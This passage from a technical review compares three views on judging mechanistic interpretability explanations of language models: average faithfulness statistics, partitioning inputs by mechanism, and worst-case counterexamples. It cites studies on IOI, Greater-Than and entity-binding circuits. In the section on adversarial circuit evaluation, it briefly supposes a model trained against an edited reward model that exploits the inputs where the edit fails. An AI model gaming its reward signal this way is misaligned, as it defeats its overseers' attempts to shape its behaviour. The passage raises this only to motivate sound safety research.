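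If the instability comes from noisy estimates, better statistics should reduce it, and to some extent they do. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored edges with a more accurate approximation and got circuits that agreed across samples at least as well as the standard method's, and often better. They could not remove the instability caused by rewording prompts, which they attribute to different circuits for different sentence patterns. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead ran the search on 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset and kept only the edges it selected consistently. With 99.9% confidence, each of these edges would stay in the circuit after any change to a set number of examples. For IOI on GPT-2 small, this gave the same accuracy as the standard method with 58% fewer edges. *CIRCUS* (2026) similarly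 counts how often an edge stays in the circuit when the analyst's settings change.

### Declaring what the average covers

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies the same thinking to the score of a circuit or simplified model that somebody has already found. The researcher first declares an input distribution, which is a rule for drawing inputs, and an intervention distribution, which is a rule for drawing interventions. The second rule might specify which activations to swap and which other input to take them from. Each test draws an input X and an intervention I and produces a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over both distributions:

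θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Because the score has limits, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. To get within ε of θ with probability at least 1 − δ, the researcher needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For an interval of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / (2 × 0.0025) = 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 tests. An interval of ±0.01 takes 25 times as many.

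An experiment on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset shows why a claim about an average effect should state the intervention distribution. Asiaee cut one layer of a small digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, keeping the units whose activity varied most, and tested how often the smaller network gave the same answer as the original after both received some activations from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed on 68.9%, so either figure is close to meaningless without the swap rate.

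### Checking the results along the way

The figure of 738 holds only if the researcher fixes it in advance and checks the result once. In practice, people check after 100 tests, again after 200, and stop when the result looks good. Each check is another opportunity for the interval to exclude the true value by chance. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal curve, ten evenly spaced checks raise the probability that at least one interval excludes the true value from 5% to about 19%, and if the checks continue indefinitely, one eventually will.

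A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all the looks that could ever happen, and gives the look after n tests a share of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The researcher can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. But the interval is wider. After 738 tests it is ±0.109 instead of ±0.05, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes 4,172 tests.

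Asiaee also uses a tighter interval based on betting. For each possible value of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains the values for which the gambler has not yet reached $20. When the scores hardly vary, the gambler soon reaches $20 by betting against wrong values, so the interval narrows quickly.

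Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small with denoising patches. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the simple sequence gave intervals of about ±0.070 and the betting version about ±0.005. The betting version established a recovery of at least 0.95 for the 13-head circuit after 357 tests, while the simple one had still not done so after 2,000. The 3-head circuit reached the same threshold after 840 tests. On the digit network, with 500 evaluations per setting, the intervals from both versions contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed, even when the evaluator checked the results after every ten tests. These guarantees cover a single circuit chosen beforehand, so a researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction.

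### Shrinking the estimates for small groups

Small groups of prompts produce the least reliable averages in a study. Statisticians often pull such estimates towards the overall average, a method known as shrinkage. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 0.8 on average but by only 0.2 in a small group of prompts, and the group's estimate has a standard error of 0.3. Suppose also that the true effects of such groups have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the overall average. The group's own estimate then gets a weight of

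w = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.308

and the overall average gets the rest:

0.308 × 0.2 + 0.692 × 0.8 = 0.62

The researcher measured 0.2, but a group that stands out in noisy data usually does so partly by luck, so its effect on new prompts will probably be closer to average. The standard deviation of the true effects, also 0.2, can be estimated from the data too. If the group estimates have a variance of 0.13 and sampling error accounts for 0.09 of it, the remaining 0.04 is the variance of the true effects.

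Shrinkage matters less with more data. With 16 times as many prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.075, and if the group's estimate stayed at 0.2, the shrunken estimate would be 0.27. Adding prompts is usually easy, so it is better than relying on the formula. Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage for a different purpose, to make the edge averages in circuit discovery more stable.

Shrinkage assumes that the groups' effects cluster around a common value, so it can hide a group that relies on a different mechanism. With the same numbers, a group with an estimated effect of −0.4 would get a shrunken estimate of +0.43, and the report would not show the negative effect. The group's original estimate would be more than three standard deviations from the overall average, even after allowing for sampling error, so the researcher should question the assumption before using the formula.

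### Reversals behind a precise average

The main objection to the first view is that a narrow interval around an average doesn't show how often the effect reverses. The five invented prompts in the first section had an average effect of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. With 10,000 prompts and the same spread, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.88 to 0.92. If the effects followed a bell curve, the effect would still be negative on about 23% of prompts. More data would narrow the interval further without changing that share.

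Supporters of averages can reply that the share of reversals is also a population mean, so 738 tests are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. If none of the 738 reverses, the true share is probably below 0.4%. This is useful for researchers who want to know how often an intervention backfires, but it doesn't identify the prompts where that happens or explain why. A researcher who needs a guarantee for every input needs worst-case results instead.

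Miller and colleagues make a related criticism of the IOI circuit, which they found faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They suspect that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its average is good partly because very high scores cancel very low ones.

Wu and colleagues consider most of the extreme scores harmless. In their experiments, the worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full network's output barely changed between the clean and corrupted versions. Faithfulness divides by that change, so when the change is small, even a small gap between circuit and network produces an extreme score. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.9. The circuit is off by less than 1 logit on both, but it scores 88% on the first and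 900% on the second. The mean of these percentages is 494%, whereas dividing the circuit's mean logit difference by the network's gives 107%. A report should therefore say which of the two averages it uses.

Small denominators don't explain all of the variation, though. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, a range that excludes the extremes.

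### What clipping removes

Asiaee's intervals require a score between 0 and 1, but recovery can fall outside that range. The framework therefore clips it, counting negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Three invented components show how clipping changes an average.

| Component | Recovery on half the prompts | Recovery on the other half | Mean | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
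| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Components A, B and C look the same after clipping, although A helps a little on every prompt, B overshoots on half the prompts and has the opposite effect on the rest, and C has no average effect.

Faithfulness scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are common. In Rai and colleagues' tables, 125 of 817 scores fall outside it, with a minimum of −0.85 and a maximum of 2.49. They left the scores unclipped so as not to misrepresent the data. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which clipping would have turned into a perfect score even though the circuit's logit difference was more than three times the full network's.

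Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may come from interventions that put the network into unnatural states, and so may not reflect meaningful effects. That is plausible for a recovery of 80, but less so for one of −0.6. Clipping is also less of a problem when the clipped mean is close to 1. With a clipped mean of 0.972, like the 13-head circuit's, at most 2.8% of tests can have zero or negative recovery, whereas with a clipped mean of 0.6, up to 40% can.

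A researcher can also use wider clipping limits, such as −1 and 2, which would preserve every value in the table above. This would triple the range, and the number of tests in Hoeffding's formula grows with the square of the range, so an interval of ±0.05 would take 6,640 tests instead of 738.

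## Second view: different inputs are processed by different mechanisms

Researchers who take the second view want to know which inputs an explanation fails on, which an average score does not show. They argue that a middling score often arises because the explanation is right about one region of inputs and wrong about another, where the network uses a different mechanism.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network whose score is misleading in this way. It takes two inputs, each true or false, and outputs "true" only if both are true. It gets all four combinations right. The proposed explanation is that one unit stores the first input and another stores the second. Testing both units on all 16 ordered pairs of combinations takes 32 swaps, of which 26 turn out as predicted, for an interchange intervention accuracy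 (IIA) of 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues say that a higher score gives researchers more justification for reasoning about the explanation instead of the network. But working through the network's weights shows that it is right on all 24 swaps that should end in "false" and on only two of the eight that should end in "true". In both of those two, the paired combinations are identical, so the swap changes nothing.

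IIA can also understate the share of inputs an explanation fits, because each swap involves two inputs. If an explanation holds for 70% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever either input is outside that 70%, only 49% of random swaps succeed (0.7 × 0.7).

### Finding the inputs that an explanation fits

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, searched for such regions in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT read two sentences that differed in one word and judged whether the first implied the second. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but if both sentences contain "not", the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm therefore works out which word is more general, then reverses the answer if there is a "not".

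The team chose one internal vector and swapped it between every pair of their 2,678 examples, which took about 7 million swaps. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the output that the algorithm predicts, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If a coin toss had decided whether each pair matched, they would have expected practically no set larger than 20. The examples in the largest set also shared a narrow vocabulary, using only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset.

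Some sets would pass this test without supporting the explanation. If the first word is the more general one in every example, no swap should change the output, so swapping a vector with no influence on the output would give the predicted result every time. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only sets that also contained examples where the second word is more general. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) made this a general rule in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They called a pair of inputs "impactful" if the swap should change the output, and required at least one such pair in every set. This requirement is weak, because nearly all the other swaps in the set could still be uninformative.

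The largest set covered less than 4% of the examples. BERT may have handled the rest by some other method, or stored the relation between the words in different places for different inputs, a possibility the 2020 paper raises. The researchers may also have swapped the wrong thing. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the directions in a network's activations that best carry a proposed variable, then swaps along those directions instead of swapping whole vectors. The method reached an IIA of 100% on a language model fine-tuned to solve a task modelled on the 2020 dataset. A partial score can therefore come from a poor choice of what to swap, and researchers should try to improve that choice before concluding that the network treats some inputs differently.

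### Combining several explanations

If the best available choice still gives an IIA of 70%, the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They also consider the search for perfect sets too rigid, because a single failed swap excludes an input. They instead combine several high-level models and use each for its own group of inputs.

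One of these models, the trivial model, claims only that the network turns the input into the right answer. It is always accurate because it makes no claim about the steps in between, so it takes the inputs that no other model fits. The strength of a combination is the share of inputs that the other models cover:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs)

Strength trades off against faithfulness, which here means IIA. A researcher who demands higher faithfulness usually has to leave more inputs to the trivial model. The search works like this:

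1. For each candidate model, swap the relevant state between every pair of inputs in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both swaps match the model's prediction, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Starting with the inputs that have the most matches, add inputs to the model's group for as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

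Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Their candidate models differed in what a layer stores: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, every model except the trivial one got a partial score. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models at faithfulness thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but not at 0.8.

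The second task was to evaluate logical expressions that join two truth values with "and" or "or", with optional "nots". There are 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with perfect faithfulness required, no single model covered more than about half of them, but one pair of models covered 75% and another covered 88%.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The search gives priority to the largest group, so adding a candidate model can hardly reduce the share of inputs covered and is likely to increase it somewhat even if the added model is wrong. The score also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, so if two models divide the inputs evenly, half of all possible swaps go uncounted. The search used every possible input, which left no new ones for testing the groups. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their idea with groups defined by the size of the first number, but the groups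 in their results come from the search, not from such a rule.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a test on new inputs. Their main example is a version of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned to compute

o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3

Each of o1, o2 and o3 is a comparison between two tokens in the prompt, such as whether the second and fourth are the same, and each is true about half the time. The network gets 99.7% of answers right.

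1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be due to a failure at the task itself. This filter can introduce a bias of its own.
2. Find an internal state that seems to carry a proposed variable. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a crude hypothesis whose only variable was the answer, o5. Distributed alignment search found an almost perfect match at the end of the prompt, where the network has to produce the answer anyway, and a partial match at an earlier token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.
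3. Swap that state between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
4. Look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links, adds one input at a time and keeps the largest group it reaches. It can then remove that group and search again. The inputs left over form the last bucket.
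5. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and test it on inputs that played no part in its training.

In the logic task, (o1 AND o2) was false for the inputs in one bucket and true for those in the other. When (o1 AND o2) is false, o5 always equals o3, so a state that carried only o3 would be indistinguishable from one that carried o5 on those inputs.

Li and colleagues don't calculate the overall score for such a state, but it follows from the formula. After a swap, the network takes (o1 AND o2) from the base input and o3 from the source. The hypothesis predicts that the output will be the source's o5. If (o1 AND o2) is the same in both inputs, the output always matches the prediction. If it differs, either the output or the prediction is true regardless of o3, and the other equals the source's o3, so they match half the time. Assuming that o1, o2 and o3 are independent,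 (o1 AND o2) is true for a quarter of inputs.

| Value of (o1 AND o2) | Share of random pairs | Success rate | Contribution to IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False in both inputs | 9/16 | 1.0 | 0.5625 |
| True in both inputs | 1/16 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| True in one, false in the other | 6/16 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| All pairs | 1 | | 0.8125 |

The measured 0.78 is close to 0.8125. (The tiny network at the start of this section has the same score by coincidence.) A state with no effect on the output would score about 0.53 by the same method.

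A state that carries o3 and a state that carries o5 but fails at random on 22% of swaps would both have an IIA of 0.78, but the links between inputs would differ. With random failures, about 61% of pairs would be linked, and no large group of inputs would have close to 98% of its pairs linked. A state that carries o3 links every pair of inputs in which (o1 AND o2) is false, and those inputs make up three quarters of the total.

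In this bucket, half of the swaps should change the answer, so success is informative. In the other bucket, (o1 AND o2) is true, so o5 is true as well, and every swap should leave the output as "true". Even a state with no role in the computation would score 100% there. The 2021 rule would exclude that bucket because it has no impactful pairs.

Li and colleagues next added (o1 AND o2) to the hypothesis as a variable, o4, and repeated the procedure at a site in layer 5 that partly matched o4. This time o1 was false for every input in the target bucket, so they concluded that o4 breaks down into o1 and o2. But success in this bucket is trivial too, because o4 is false whenever o1 is false, and swapping one false o4 for another should change nothing. A separate search found o1 itself at the same site, which is better evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that the network follows the formula as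 written rather than (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same answers by different steps.

### Rescue by partition

A critic could reply that this method can make any explanation look good, because even a bad one will fit if researchers discard enough inputs. In a task with yes/no answers, a researcher could swap a state that has no influence, keep only the inputs whose answer is "yes", and report an IIA of 100%. In the extreme case, every input gets its own explanation, as when researchers trace a separate circuit for a single prompt.

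Defenders of the second view can answer that a group is real only if researchers can predict which new inputs belong to it and can describe it without mentioning whether the swaps succeed. For example, they could describe a group as "prompts that ask about the first person in the list" but not as "prompts on which the explanation works". Honest causal forests have a similar safeguard. The trivial buckets in the logic task show why many of the swaps inside the group should also have to change the output.

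The first logic bucket meets all of these conditions. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the values of o1, o2 and o3 and another on features of the network's activations. Both could predict the bucket of unseen inputs, and their predictions largely agreed. But this is an easy case, because the researchers wrote the formula and knew which distinctions to look for.

Li and colleagues' entity-binding experiment used Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which they had not trained for the task. Each prompt listed ten people filling containers with liquids, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked a question such as who had filled the cup. They tested the explanation that the network finds the answer by its position in the list. When they swapped the state at the last token between 512 correctly answered prompts, only 24% of pairs were linked. The dense bucket contained mostly prompts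 about the first three items or the last one, while the other bucket contained those about the middle. A simple rule based on position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs were linked. A second classifier, which used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, raised these figures to 98% and 97%.

This is the strongest of the three experiments. Anyone can apply the position rule to a new prompt before making a swap. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already checked one position at a time in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that the explanation works best at the two ends of a list. Success also isn't trivial, because if the questions are spread evenly over the four positions, three quarters of the swaps inside the group should change the answer. The main weakness is that the new prompts came from the same template as the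 old ones. The more accurate classifier also relies on a set of internal features, which is harder to describe than a position in a list.

The factual-recall experiment is much less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences about the language people speak in a city. Li and colleagues searched for a part of the activations that carried the language but not the country, the continent or other facts about the city. The best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of pairs were linked. Even so, the method found two buckets with an IIA of around 98%, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. A classifier reproduced the buckets on unseen inputs with 90% accuracy.

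These buckets are predictable and easy to describe, but swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a swap that did nothing would always succeed on such pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the candidate separates a few large language groups without representing language in general. The buckets don't establish even that, because swapping activations that the network ignored would produce the same pattern.

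Researchers can avoid some of these problems by defining the groups before they intervene. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to certain prompts, such as those whose result falls in a particular range. The researchers matched neurons to rules by checking which prompts activated them, and could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation. They then ablated each rule's neurons and measured accuracy on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the prompts to which the rule applied. The ablation results could not have influenced the grouping, so this is good evidence that different prompts depend on different neurons. The difference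 is one of degree, though, and according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), one neuron may take part in several rules.

### Mechanisms that mix on the same input

Sorting inputs into groups assumes that each input mainly uses one mechanism. In entity binding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms operating on the same prompt. To separate them, they designed swaps for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In their example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The replacement state comes from a prompt that pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

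- If the state carries a position, the network should choose the second item in the original list and answer "jam".
- If it carries the name in the question, which they call the lexical mechanism, the network should look up Ann in the original list and answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the reflexive mechanism, the network should answer "pie".

With 20 items in the list, position controlled the answer at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers fell close to the predicted position, as if the network had only a rough idea of where to look. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore modelled the network's score for each item as a sum:

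score(item) = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the position that the state carries, narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single item. The researchers fitted this model to swaps that covered all 8,000 combinations of the three predicted items, with 150 swaps per combination, and held back 30% of the combinations for validation and testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the model's predictions and the network's output probabilities averaged 0.95. A model that assigned all the probability to one position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely, but it is a weak baseline because it allows for no uncertainty. The bell curve alone averaged about 0.76, so the other two mechanisms account for only about 0.19 of the 0.51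 improvement over that baseline. The full model predicts averages over 150 swaps, and individual swaps may vary more.

The design of transformers helps explain when each mechanism matters. Information only moves forward through the text, so the network can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", and it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name that has "tea" stored with it. The lexical mechanism should therefore be of little use when the answer comes before the word in the question. In prompts with three entities per item, removing the lexical term barely changed the similarity when the answer came first (0.95 to 0.94) but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last. Removing the reflexive term lowered it from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when the answer came last. Researchers can read word order off the prompt,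 as the critic demands, and they also have a reason to expect it to matter.

However, all three mechanisms can contribute to one answer, and their weights change gradually along the list, so the prompts don't fall into separate groups. The bucket of prompts about the ends of the list is the range in which position dominates, and that range can move. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position had almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. A rule such as "the first three items and the last" may therefore fail on longer prompts for the same task.

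## Third view: a failure counts against the proposed mechanism

If the position rule for entity binding stops working on longer prompts, a researcher who holds the second view redefines the group of prompts the rule covers, while one who holds the third view treats the failure as evidence against the explanation. A proposed mechanism is a claim about what the network does on every input of some class, such as all IOI sentences. One clear counterexample in that class shows that the explanation is incomplete, even if its average score is high.

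*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives two reasons why rare failures matter. The first is that if components outside the circuit take over on a few inputs, the average hardly changes, but researchers have missed part of how the network works. The second reason is safety. Suppose researchers edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values. Training pushes the other model towards high scores, so it may exploit the inputs on which the edit fails. An average over ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how the edit will perform in that case.

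### Swapping everything that shouldn't matter

The strict standard goes back to *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which describes a test developed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain changes to its activations should not impair the behaviour being explained. Researchers make all of those changes at once and check whether the behaviour persists.

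Suppose a network reads three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D reports whether either check succeeded, while component C and the third number play no part. Two kinds of swap should then be harmless on the input (5, 6, 7):

- Researchers can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. They can't do the same with B, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
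- They can replace C's activation with one from any input. They can also feed A the second and third numbers from any input, since A is supposed to use only the first.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each component in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then does the same for the components that feed into that one. A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs, up to 51 in one experiment.

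That experiment used a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. A score of 100% means the network performs as well as it does untouched, and 0% means it does no better than it would if the right answers were shuffled. Redwood tested three claims about the mechanism. The first claim scored 88% with the second and 84% with the third, but all three together scored 72%, because more specific claims lead to more swaps. A second experiment tested the usual account of induction, in which a network that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. This simple account recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood raised this to 86% by adding further routes for information and letting the network compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

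Causal scrubbing has strict requirements for which swaps a hypothesis must withstand, but these scores are averages over many runs, so a hypothesis can fail on some inputs and still score well. Redwood acknowledged that it was inconsistent to demand perfectly equivalent swaps and then accept imperfect scores. One of the method's creators later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Even a high score doesn't prove a hypothesis, because when two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a component detects.

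### The worst pairs in a million

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three circuits on individual inputs. Two were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the third was the docstring circuit in a four-layer network, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination, giving a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on the clean prompt, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and compared the output with the full network's.

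They measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the full network gives a token, and q is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is 0 if the two agree on every token, and it becomes large if the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that the network rates as likely. If the network gave one answer a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that answer 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015%. Networks rarely put all the probability on one answer, so these figures are only a rough guide. The divergence compares the circuit with the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits separately on the prompts that the network gets wrong.

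In the main experiment, any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one. The published explanation of IOI involves only names, so it shouldn't matter if the corrupted prompt mentions a different place or object. A critic could object that a bad result may come from an odd corrupted prompt, since researchers had originally tested these circuits on closely matched pairs. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a million matched pairs. In the IOI pairs, both prompts had the same place and object.

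| Circuit | Corrupted prompt | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

The critic is partly right, because matching reduced every figure and cut the mean for IOI by almost 90%. But the worst matched pair for IOI was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst for docstring was 9 above.

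The matched results are also easier to trust. In two of the ten worst unmatched IOI pairs, the published list gives the right name as the circuit's most likely answer, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13. The ten worst matched pairs are clear failures, because the circuit wrongly repeats the giver's name in all of them. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The full network answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob".

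The Greater-Than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst matched pairs, the circuit's top prediction was always an acceptable year. The worst unmatched pairs were also easy to explain, because they combined a clean prompt about a year such as 1694, which leaves few possible endings, with a corrupted prompt about a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

The other two circuits had less predictable failures. Seven of the ten worst unmatched docstring pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit output "file" in all seven, although none of the clean prompts contained the word. This fits the critic's objection, but it also suggests that components outside the circuit help determine the output.

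For IOI, many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and the team speculates that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only when a romantic object appears. The idea came from looking at the failures, and it doesn't explain why four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involved a basketball. Still, the published explanation gives the object no role, so if the circuit fails more often with some objects than others, those failures are within the circuit's scope. The dataset had only eight objects, and the circuit might do worse on others.

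### Testing circuits against a null hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether published circuits have the properties of an ideal one. (Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both this paper and *Causal Scrubbing*.) Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that researchers keep unless the data make it implausible. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so the circuit passes unless the data contradict it.

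- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network are about equally likely to get the better score on a random input. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains have no statistical relation to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit matters. To get a baseline, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. Removing a genuine connection should have a larger effect in more than 90% of comparisons.

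They tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks, and two synthetic ones from networks built to run a known program.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

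Greater-Than failed all three tests, although it did best in the adversarial evaluation. One reason is that the minimality test penalises surplus connections, and the team could remove about half of this circuit's connections without making it less faithful. Another is that the equivalence test doesn't measure the size of errors. A circuit that scored 0.01 logits below the network on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because a test can miss a real flaw, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often this happens with their tests.

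These circuits are far from ideal, but two more flexible tests show that they are also far from arbitrary. The tests start from the opposite assumption, that the circuit is nothing special, and require it to beat random circuits at least 90% of the time. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random connections came from the whole network.

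### Could any explanation pass?

Some researchers doubt that a compact explanation of a large network can hold without exception. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because circuits change with the wording of a prompt and people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one example, they patched a circuit taken from one sentence to promote plural verbs in another, but the network favoured singular verbs. Their point about small denominators in faithfulness scores doesn't apply to the adversarial results, because those use KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the size of the network's effect.

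Even tiny networks are difficult to explain completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to researchers who hope to explain networks fully. The center did not think the field was close to fully understanding the networks in the set.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation it takes to guarantee a network's performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The team trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running each network on all 16.8 million possible inputs established an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part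 of the explanation took about 4 million times less arithmetic than this exhaustive check but guaranteed only 95.3%. A shorter proof reduced the arithmetic by another factor of 16 and guaranteed 70.2%. The bound fell, even though the networks were just as accurate, because the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, and these pessimistic assumptions compound from one component to the next.

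Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing. The creator who had doubts about the scores later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network larger than a toy, and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy networks. The two later studies have had more influence as warnings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests.

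### Narrower claims and high percentiles

Defenders of the third view can keep the standard but narrow the claim. If researchers state in advance which inputs an explanation covers, failures on other inputs don't count against it. Any explanation would pass if researchers could exclude inputs that failed, such as those with kisses and necklaces, after seeing the results.

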